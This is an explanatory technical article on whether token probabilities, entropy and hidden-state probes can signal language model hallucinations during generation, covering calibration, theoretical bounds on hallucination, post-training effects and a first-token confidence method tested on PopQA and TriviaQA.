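# Token probabilities as a run-time signal of language model reliability, compared with checking finished text

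## What a language model computes before it writes a word

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Before each new token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. One token from the list is added to the text, and most chat software then discards the probabilities.

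Language models hallucinate, meaning they present false or unsupported statements as fact, in the same fluent prose as true ones. If the discarded probabilities behind a false sentence differ from those behind a true one, a system could use them to compute a warning score while the model is still writing. Such a score is an in-generation measurement. A finished-text check instead judges only the written output, and can be done by a person, a program or another model, or by comparing the text with sources.

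### One step of generation

A step begins with the context: the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The software cuts this text into tokens and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and at the end a final layer converts the last vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative or large, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities, a path that Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, trace from prompt to output. The formula, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give it, is

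$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/t)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/t)}$$

where $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $t$ is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to one.

Temperature changes how much the tokens' probabilities differ. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 3, the first token is about 20 times as probable as the second at temperature 1, about 400 times at 0.5, and about 4.5 times at 2.

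Then the software picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after excluding the least probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value. The new token joins the context and the computation runs again. The notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course in language processing, describe this loop as one pass through the network per token until the model produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but on large serving systems it can still produce different text from the same prompt, because small rounding differences shift the probabilities and sometimes change which token is most probable.

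Anyone monitoring a model through its token probabilities needs to know whether they are raw or adjusted for settings such as temperature. In *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, the raw distribution corresponds to sampling at temperature 1. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, reports probabilities from the model's raw output, before it applies temperature or penalties. If the operator has set a temperature other than 1, these are not the probabilities vLLM used to draw the token. The operator can change a setting to get the adjusted probabilities instead.

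### The capital of Australia

Suppose three models receive the words "The capital of Australia is", and only three next tokens are possible. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Greedy choice | Log-probability of that choice | Entropy (nats) | Top-two margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Canberra | −0.03 | 0.154 | 0.95 |
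| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Canberra | −0.92 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | Sydney | −0.03 | 0.154 | 0.95 |

The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Values nearer zero mean a more probable token. The top-two margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the whole distribution is spread, and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) defines it in the usual way:

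$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For Model A, the three terms are 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, so the entropy is 0.154 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and its maximum with three tokens is 1.10 nats, so Model B is close to the maximum.

Under greedy decoding, A and B both write "Canberra", so a reader or a fact-checking program cannot tell from that word alone that B was near a three-way toss-up. The two distributions show the difference immediately. Sampling many answers from each model would also reveal some of it.

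The distributions for A and C, by contrast, contain the same three probabilities attached to different cities, so entropy, margin and the log-probability of the chosen token are all equal. No score built from these quantities can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, so a reader would have to check the answers against an atlas.

Entropy does not depend on which token the software picks, whereas log-probability is specific to that token. If Model A samples at temperature 1, it writes "Sydney" about twice in a hundred runs. The entropy in those runs is still 0.154 nats, but the log-probability of the written token falls to −3.91, so a monitor that tracks only entropy misses the error. At temperature 2, Model A's probability for Canberra drops to 0.80 and its entropy rises to 0.63 nats, even though the network is unchanged. A threshold tuned on raw values can therefore flag different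 tokens when applied to temperature-adjusted values.

A wide spread can also arise because many next words are reasonable. Holtzman and colleagues point out that in some contexts there are tens or hundreds of them. A real model might continue the Australian sentence with "the", "located" or "a", which would raise its entropy without any uncertainty about the city. Shorinwa and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty in the outcome itself, such as tomorrow's temperature, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, such as the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave that digit as 6, but it is 5. The entropy of a single distribution does not distinguish between these causes.

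### From one token to a whole answer

A language model produces a probability distribution for each token of an answer, and a reliability score has to reduce these distributions to one number. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compute six such scores. Three use entropy: its maximum and mean over the whole answer, and its mean over the first 20 tokens. The others are the lowest probability of any top-ranked token, the mean margin between the top two tokens, and the mean negative log-probability of the tokens written.

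Averaging corrects for length. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it shrinks as the text gets longer, whatever the quality. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give a product of only 0.12, but their mean log-probability is −0.105, the same as for a single token at 0.9. However, averaging can hide an early error. Every probability is conditional on the text so far, and Shorinwa and colleagues warn that a wrong early token can make all the tokens after it highly probable. If Model A has drawn "Sydney" by chance, a following clause about the harbour may be highly predictable, and its many high values then outweigh the one low value in the average.

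The resulting score can be judged on calibration and on ranking. It is well calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

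A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score in that example leaves the AUROC unchanged but destroys any calibration the scores had. If a model is right 80% of the time, giving every answer a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ranking is enough for a system that only has to choose which answers to send for review, but a system that shows users a percentage also needs calibration.

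### Hidden states and probes

A language model computes the next-token distribution last, after its layers have produced vectors called hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each of the 32 layers produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. The hidden states are therefore much larger than a few summary numbers, and they may contain information that the probabilities don't reflect.

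A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from these vectors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use the form

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are weights learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In their case the output is the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. The language model itself can stay as it was.

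A probe learns to detect the property marked by its training labels, which may not be the property its user cares about. Goel and colleagues built 1,400 multi-step arithmetic exercises from 500 problems and planted a wrong intermediate result in 900 of them. Across five model variants, a probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, while none of the probability-based signals for which they report results exceeded 0.70. But the same probe performed near chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

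### What a check reads, when its result is used, what it compares with

Shorinwa and colleagues divide methods into white-box, which need access to a model's probabilities or hidden states, and black-box, which need only its text. This division is based on the information a check uses, not on when someone uses the result or what the check compares the answer with. People easily confuse these distinctions.

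*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package whose least computationally demanding scorers use the token probabilities of a single answer. These scorers require no extra generation and add no delay, but each returns one score for the whole response. A length-normalised probability, for instance, needs the final token count. The token probabilities are therefore available during generation, but the score is available only when the text is complete. A system can use that score to withhold a bad answer or flag it later, but not to stop generation partway through a sentence. A system could stop earlier if it tracked the highest entropy so far, because once that value crosses a threshold, say at the twelfth token, no later token can lower it. Some text checks can also run before generation ends. For example, a program that looks for syntax errors can reject a line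 of code before the model has finished the file.

Using a result before the model produces the next token is the most demanding case. It is feasible with hidden states because they exist before the software selects a token, as *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) points out. Acting early does reduce accuracy somewhat. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a trained detector on the opening parts of answers to exam questions that require several steps of reasoning. The detector's AUROC was 4.9 points lower with the first 5% of the tokens than with the full answer.

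Many systems let a model call tools by writing commands that other software executes. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a hidden-state check that ran at several stages in the writing of 500 such calls. The check's average probability of an unsupported parameter was about 20% before the call began, 16% after the model had named the tool, and 95% at the token position where the unsupported parameter appeared. The signal rose only when the error appeared, but this was still early enough to be useful because a command has no effect until other software runs it.

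The source a check compares against matters most for Model C. Entropy and log-probability compare the model only with itself, because they measure how strongly it favoured one continuation over others. Comparing repeated answers to the same question also does this, although the answers are text. A probe uses only the model's internal state at run time, but its training may have used outside information. Obeso and colleagues trained their probe on labels from another model that searched the web, so it learned which internal patterns went with invented names, but it does not look up the name it is checking.

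Checking a claim against an outside source can catch errors that a model makes consistently. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that states the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, where a retrieved central bank record has 5.00%. The model may have been entirely consistent but trained on outdated data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise finds that, for errors that are both confident and self-consistent, uncertainty is a weak signal and comparison with external evidence is the most direct one. However, Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a model.

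### The case for measuring during generation

The argument for measuring during generation is that it keeps information the text loses, can be done early and adds little overhead. The claim about overhead is the easiest to support. The probes in *Weakly Supervised Distillation* took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.33 seconds to generate the answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) puts the overhead of exporting every token's entropy at about 2.4%.

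They also tested how useful the lost information is. They put 200 questions to four small open models. Half had known answers, and half invited invention by asking about such things as nonexistent people and fictional diseases. Entropy reached a pooled AUROC of 0.757, while no single feature of the text, such as length or hedging phrases, exceeded 0.70. They then used each signal to decide which answers to verify. Without any checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Verifying 10% of answers raised this to 79.2% when they were selected by length and to 81.7% when they were selected by entropy. The gain over length is modest, and it comes from better choosing which answers to verify, not from replacing verification.

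A model can produce wrong tokens with low entropy. Model C does this, and so did real models in Mason and Anand's tests, which produced invented citations with lower entropy than genuine ones. Mason and Anand's explanation of why entropy works is therefore too strong, because it claims that ordinary training cannot teach a model to combine low entropy with wrong tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) makes a more limited claim: probability signals are readily available and take little compute, but surveys have found no single measure that is reliable across all tasks and sources of error.

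The same caution applies to Mason and Anand's formal result that, under their stated assumptions, nobody who sees only text can verify a model's honesty. They give the example of a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. The honest response is to give the study's conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question behaves identically in both cases, so it must fail in one of them. This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't support using entropy, because the same network given the same question also produces the same next-token distribution in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires access to an outside source, such as a retrieved document or a database, which Mason and Anand list as a separate requirement.

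## Multiple-choice questions: when a model's probability matches its accuracy

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest test of whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often its answers are right. Each answer is a single letter, so there is no need to average probabilities over several tokens, and it can be checked against an answer key.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran this test on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and read off the probability of each letter. The letters matter because a model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

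### How to read a calibration chart

A calibration chart groups predictions into bins by probability and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against their average probability. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives two such points from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave one group of answers an average probability of 0.96, and 93% of them were right, which is close to the diagonal. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability to answers that were right only 55% of the time.

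The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a chart to one number, the average gap between probability and accuracy across the bins. Suppose one bin has 100 answers with an average probability of 0.95, and 80 are right, while another has 100 answers with an average of 0.60, and 62 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.085. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Their charts include the probability of every option, but their ECE for multiple choice uses only the most probable one.

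The probabilities from their largest models came close to matching accuracy on BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and on LogiQA, a logic test that was hard for the models. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, however, accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation, so a model can do badly on a test and still give probabilities that match its poor results.

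These probabilities compare the listed options, so they add up to one even if every option is wrong. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The model did better when the prompt proposed one answer and asked whether it was true or false. In that format it was well calibrated except for probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

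### GPT-4 before and after post-training

A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that, usually including instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more probable.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts the model's calibration on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The base model's probabilities generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse. The model's ability stayed about the same, with an average score across a range of exams of 73.7% before reinforcement learning and 74.0% after.

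Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in models trained with human feedback, and largely fixed it on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. If the logits of two options differ by 3, the higher one has a probability of 95% at temperature 1 and 77% at 2.5, so the same option still ranks first. With two options, the order of questions from most to least confident also stays the same, so AUROC does not change and errors are no easier to find, even though the probabilities are more accurate.

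A higher temperature cannot help once a probability has reached 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and the larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. That score cannot separate the right answers in this group from the wrong ones. Recalibration can still correct the percentage for the group as a whole, and with the paper's method GPT-4o's expected calibration error was at most 4.8% on every test.

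### Why learning to predict text produces calibration

The first stage of training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in contexts of a certain kind, the next token is B 70% of the time. A model that always gives B the probability $p$ has the average loss

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

if it puts the rest on whatever else follows. The loss is 0.765 at $p = 0.9$, 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.611 at 0.7, which is the minimum. Overconfidence and underconfidence both cost something, and the best probability is the observed frequency.

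A real network cannot set each probability separately, so this calculation alone does not show that training will reach the minimum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an argument that needs less. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the probabilities of all these texts by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is one again. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss is

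$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

where $\hat p(A)$ is the total probability that the model gives to these texts and $p(A)$ is their actual share of the training distribution. If the model gives them 0.6 and their share is 0.5, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. If training has reached a point where no such small adjustment helps, the two values must be equal. This is calibration at a single threshold, a weaker property than a low ECE, but it requires only that the network can represent a simple rescaling.

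Both calculations use frequencies in text, not truth, so if 97% of the relevant sentences named Sydney as Australia's capital, a well-calibrated predictor would be Model C from the previous section. *Innovation* (2026) makes this point formally about a well-known mathematical model of hallucination, which defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

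A model's probabilities probably match its accuracy on multiple-choice questions because the answers printed after exam questions are usually correct. A model that predicts the answer letter in such text is therefore also estimating which option is right.

### Why a calibrated model must make some false statements

*Innovation* describes a mathematical model from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the language model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no one can work them out from a rule. Their example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

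Suppose the training data contain a million such lunch reports, half of which appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, takes the share of reports that appear once as the chance that the next report will be new. About half of future reports will therefore be new, so a calibrated model has to give about half of its probability to reports that are not in its training data. Among these, plausible false reports far outnumber true ones, and the model has no way to distinguish them. About half of the reports it generates will therefore be false.

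Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear once, and $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. If the model is perfectly calibrated and false reports vastly outnumber true ones, the lower bound is about 49%. The bound also assumes that no unseen report is far more probable than the others.

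Kalai and Vempala do not claim that all hallucination is inevitable. Their bound does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, and it is weak for books and articles, whose titles usually appear many times in the training data. Invented citations therefore need another explanation, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one.

The bound is also compatible with false statements made at low confidence. If a calibrated model has no information about someone's birthday, it gives each of 365 dates the same small probability, so the entropy is 5.90 nats, which any monitor would detect. Kalai and colleagues report similar behaviour from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. They asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates.

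Their 2025 paper extends the result to prompted questions and to models that can reply "I don't know". It also relates generating text to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if we accept the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Apart from correction terms, the model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate as a classifier. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

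A system could avoid false statements by answering from a fixed database, using a calculator for sums and otherwise replying "I don't know". But it would not be calibrated as a predictor of text, because where a date is expected, ordinary documents contain one far more often than an admission of ignorance. It could still be calibrated in the sense used for exam questions, where a model's probabilities match its accuracy, by attaching accurate percentages to the answers it gave.

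Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing confidently after post-training because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a target of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$, and abstaining is better.

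To follow the rule, a model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right, but post-training tends to damage that estimate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this partly to developers rarely measuring calibration and partly to the conversational format. Instruction-tuned models assign significantly higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's.

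### From letters to meanings

Most questions have no lettered options. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model stays calibrated when it answers in its own words. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the largest group is right about 70% of the time.

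They extend the log-loss argument to explain why this might happen without any special training. If a model's largest group holds 70% of its answers but is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording in that group would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce the loss. They also conjecture, with partial proofs, that training makes these adjustments. This requires the network to be able to estimate, before writing the first word, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings, though it does not have to identify which meaning is correct.

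More than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics supported the prediction. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

Asking base models to reason step by step also made them poorly calibrated on mathematics, but this time they were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, yet it often made up far less than 100% of a model's answers. The theory predicts poor calibration here because a model usually cannot estimate its final answer before working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models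 whose distributions the add-ons predicted best were also the best calibrated.

### Why rewards narrow the distribution

Reinforcement learning does not penalise overconfidence the way log loss does. Suppose B is right 70% of the time and A the other 30%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it samples B with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3, it is calibrated and is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. If it always answers B, it is right 70% of the time, so a reward for correct answers alone pushes the probability of B towards 1.

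Researchers call the extreme form of this "entropy collapse". *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied training in which a program checks the answers, and found that more severe collapse accompanied worse miscalibration. It traced the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning those that earned more reward than expected. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues (2025), who control entropy through the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. If the tokens that are already probable also have the highest advantages, each update makes them more probable still.

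*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that an unrealistic assumption distorts Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change. It also cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

Calibration depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The base version and one with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses with log loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also undergone direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and does not use log loss.

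The damage seems at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to restore well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but did little to improve the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise improved the calibration of an overconfident DPO version of Llama-3.1-8B with fine-tuning designed for that purpose.

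When entropy is lower, the remaining variation can still be useful. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) used a regression to relate entropy per token to the diversity of meanings in a model's responses. Fine-tuning had a negative effect on diversity, but diversity rose more with entropy in fine-tuned models (a slope of 1.104) than in base models (0.659). Responses can differ in meaning without being wrong, so this result does not show that fine-tuning made entropy better at detecting errors.

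### Entropy neurons

A network can also widen or narrow its distribution without changing which token is most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes a mechanism for this. A neuron, a single unit inside a layer, adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. Most patterns raise some logits and lower others. An entropy neuron's pattern lies in directions to which the final layer gives almost no weight, so it has very little direct effect on any logit.

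Its effect comes through normalisation, a step that rescales the hidden state to a standard size just before the final layer. In simplified form, the logits are

$$\mathbf{u} = W\,\frac{\mathbf{h} + a\,\mathbf{n}}{\lVert \mathbf{h} + a\,\mathbf{n} \rVert}, \qquad W\mathbf{n} \approx 0$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the rest of the hidden state, $\mathbf{n}$ is the neuron's pattern, $a$ is its activation and $W$ holds the final layer's weights. When the neuron makes the whole vector longer, the division shrinks the part that the final layer uses. All the logits shrink by the same factor, as they would at a higher temperature. If the vector doubles in length, a gap of 3 between two logits becomes 1.5, and the probability of the leading option falls from 95% to 82%.

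The same work identifies token frequency neurons, which move the distribution towards or away from how common each token is in general. In both cases, entropy changes for reasons other than a new comparison between the candidate answers. This happens inside the network, before the software applies any temperature setting, so it also affects the raw probabilities.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

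If post-training makes the probabilities unreliable, developers could train a model to produce a separate estimate of whether it will be right. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with a classifier trained on trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic, and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Its estimates were often poorly calibrated outside trivia.

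In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what such training teaches. They fine-tuned ten open models, each with a probe, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. Accuracy here means the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option. On held-out topics, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73. It was 0.04 before training, when the models stated their confidence in words, though part of this difference may come from the change of format.

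They then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. It is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. Consistency and accuracy usually rise together in a competent model, but they separate when a model reliably picks a wrong answer. If it gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, consistency is 0.88 and accuracy is 0.01.

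On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its true accuracy was near zero on many questions. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialties.

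Yax and colleagues checked this explanation by testing every trained model on all the subjects. Models trained on arithmetic predicted accuracy on arithmetic, but on science and medicine their predictions followed consistency more closely. Across 38,581 test questions, the less similar a question was to the training data, the more the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training and transferred between subjects. When they attached the probe to the middle of the network, accuracy tracking largely disappeared but consistency tracking remained, so consistency tracking did not come simply from reading the final probabilities.

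Anyone with access to the option probabilities can calculate consistency from their entropy, without training a predictor. On unfamiliar subjects, the trained predictor therefore mostly estimated a quantity that was already available, although it did so before the model answered. That estimate is still useful for finding questions on which the model is undecided. Yax and colleagues suggest that errors made with high consistency may not be detectable from inside the model, because a false association learned from text can produce the same internal signal as a true one. They tested fairly small models, compressed to 4-bit precision, that answered without reasoning, so their evidence does not establish whether the same is true of larger systems.

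## Short factual questions: one look at the first token or ten more answers

Two main methods estimate how uncertain a model is about a short answer in its own words. One reads the probability distribution over the answer's first token, which adds almost no computation. The other asks the model the same question several more times and measures how well the answers agree. Gabriel and Wang (2026) compared the two on short factual questions in *The First Token Knows* and found that the first did about as well as the second.

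### First-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang have the model write one answer by greedy decoding. They find the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", and take the 100 most probable tokens at that position. After rescaling these probabilities so that they add up to one, they calculate

$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

where $K$ is 100 and $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. This is the same formula as the output consistency of Yax and colleagues, applied to 100 tokens instead of a few answer options, and it also runs from 0 to 1.

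This example uses the three models that completed "The capital of Australia is" and assumes that the other 97 tokens have zero probability. Model A's entropy of 0.154 nats gives a score of $1 - 0.154/4.605 = 0.97$. Model B, which is near a three-way toss-up, has an entropy of 1.08 nats and a score of 0.77. Its chance of being right is far below 77%, so the score is useful for ranking answers but is not the probability that an answer is right. Model C, which answered Sydney, again scores the same as Model A.

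A wrong start can make the tokens after it highly probable, and looking only at the first token avoids this problem. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which the answer to a request for an explanation about Obama is "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". In Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the token probabilities were near zero up to "Harry Potter" and close to the maximum from "Philosopher's" onwards. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) likewise found that the first token of a false passage is easier to detect than the ones after it. Of the probability-based signals tested, entropy separated these first tokens best, but it was less useful at later positions.

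The first token can also come before the point where the possible answers differ. If a model divides its probability between George Washington and George Bush, "George" may have almost all the probability, and the score will be close to 1 even though the model is uncertain which George to name. The rule for finding the first token doesn't skip articles either, so for *The Great Gatsby* the score would measure the model's confidence in "The".

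### The test on PopQA and TriviaQA

Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They told the models to answer in as few words as possible and gave them no documents to consult. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and marked it right or wrong.

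To measure agreement in meaning, they had each model write ten more answers at temperature 0.7. A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The score is the share of the ten that fell into the same group as the original answer. To measure stated confidence, they showed the model its own answer and asked it for the probability that the answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

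The AUROC values for the three signals were:

| Questions | Model | Answers right | Confidence in words | Agreement in meaning | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
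| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| Mean | | 42% | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

The first token's average lead over agreement in meaning is 0.027. To test its stability, Gabriel and Wang redrew the questions at random 1,000 times and recalculated both scores each time. The lead was statistically significant in three of the six comparisons: Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA. They therefore claim only that the first token matches agreement in meaning. Even with equal scores, the first token has the advantage of needing less computation, because it takes one generation, while agreement in meaning takes eleven plus the work of comparing them.

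The sampling settings may account for some of the lead. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%. Gabriel and Wang sampled at temperature 0.7, which changes the split to about 96 to 4, and with a top-p limit of 0.95, which then removes the second answer, so all ten samples would agree. The first-token score uses the unadjusted distribution and would still reflect the 10%. Even without these settings, ten samples give a coarse estimate. If a model gives its most likely answer 97% of the time on one question and 90% on another, all ten samples would match 74% and 35% of the time, respectively. Whenever both sets matched, the two questions would get equal agreement scores.

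One of their simpler baselines supports this explanation. It counts how many of the ten samples begin with the same word as the original answer, so it is roughly a sampled version of the first-token score. Its mean AUROC was 0.752, and the first-token score beat it significantly in all six comparisons. Reading the distribution directly seems to give more information than drawing ten samples from it. Gabriel and Wang did not tune the sampling settings for each test, and better settings might narrow the gap.

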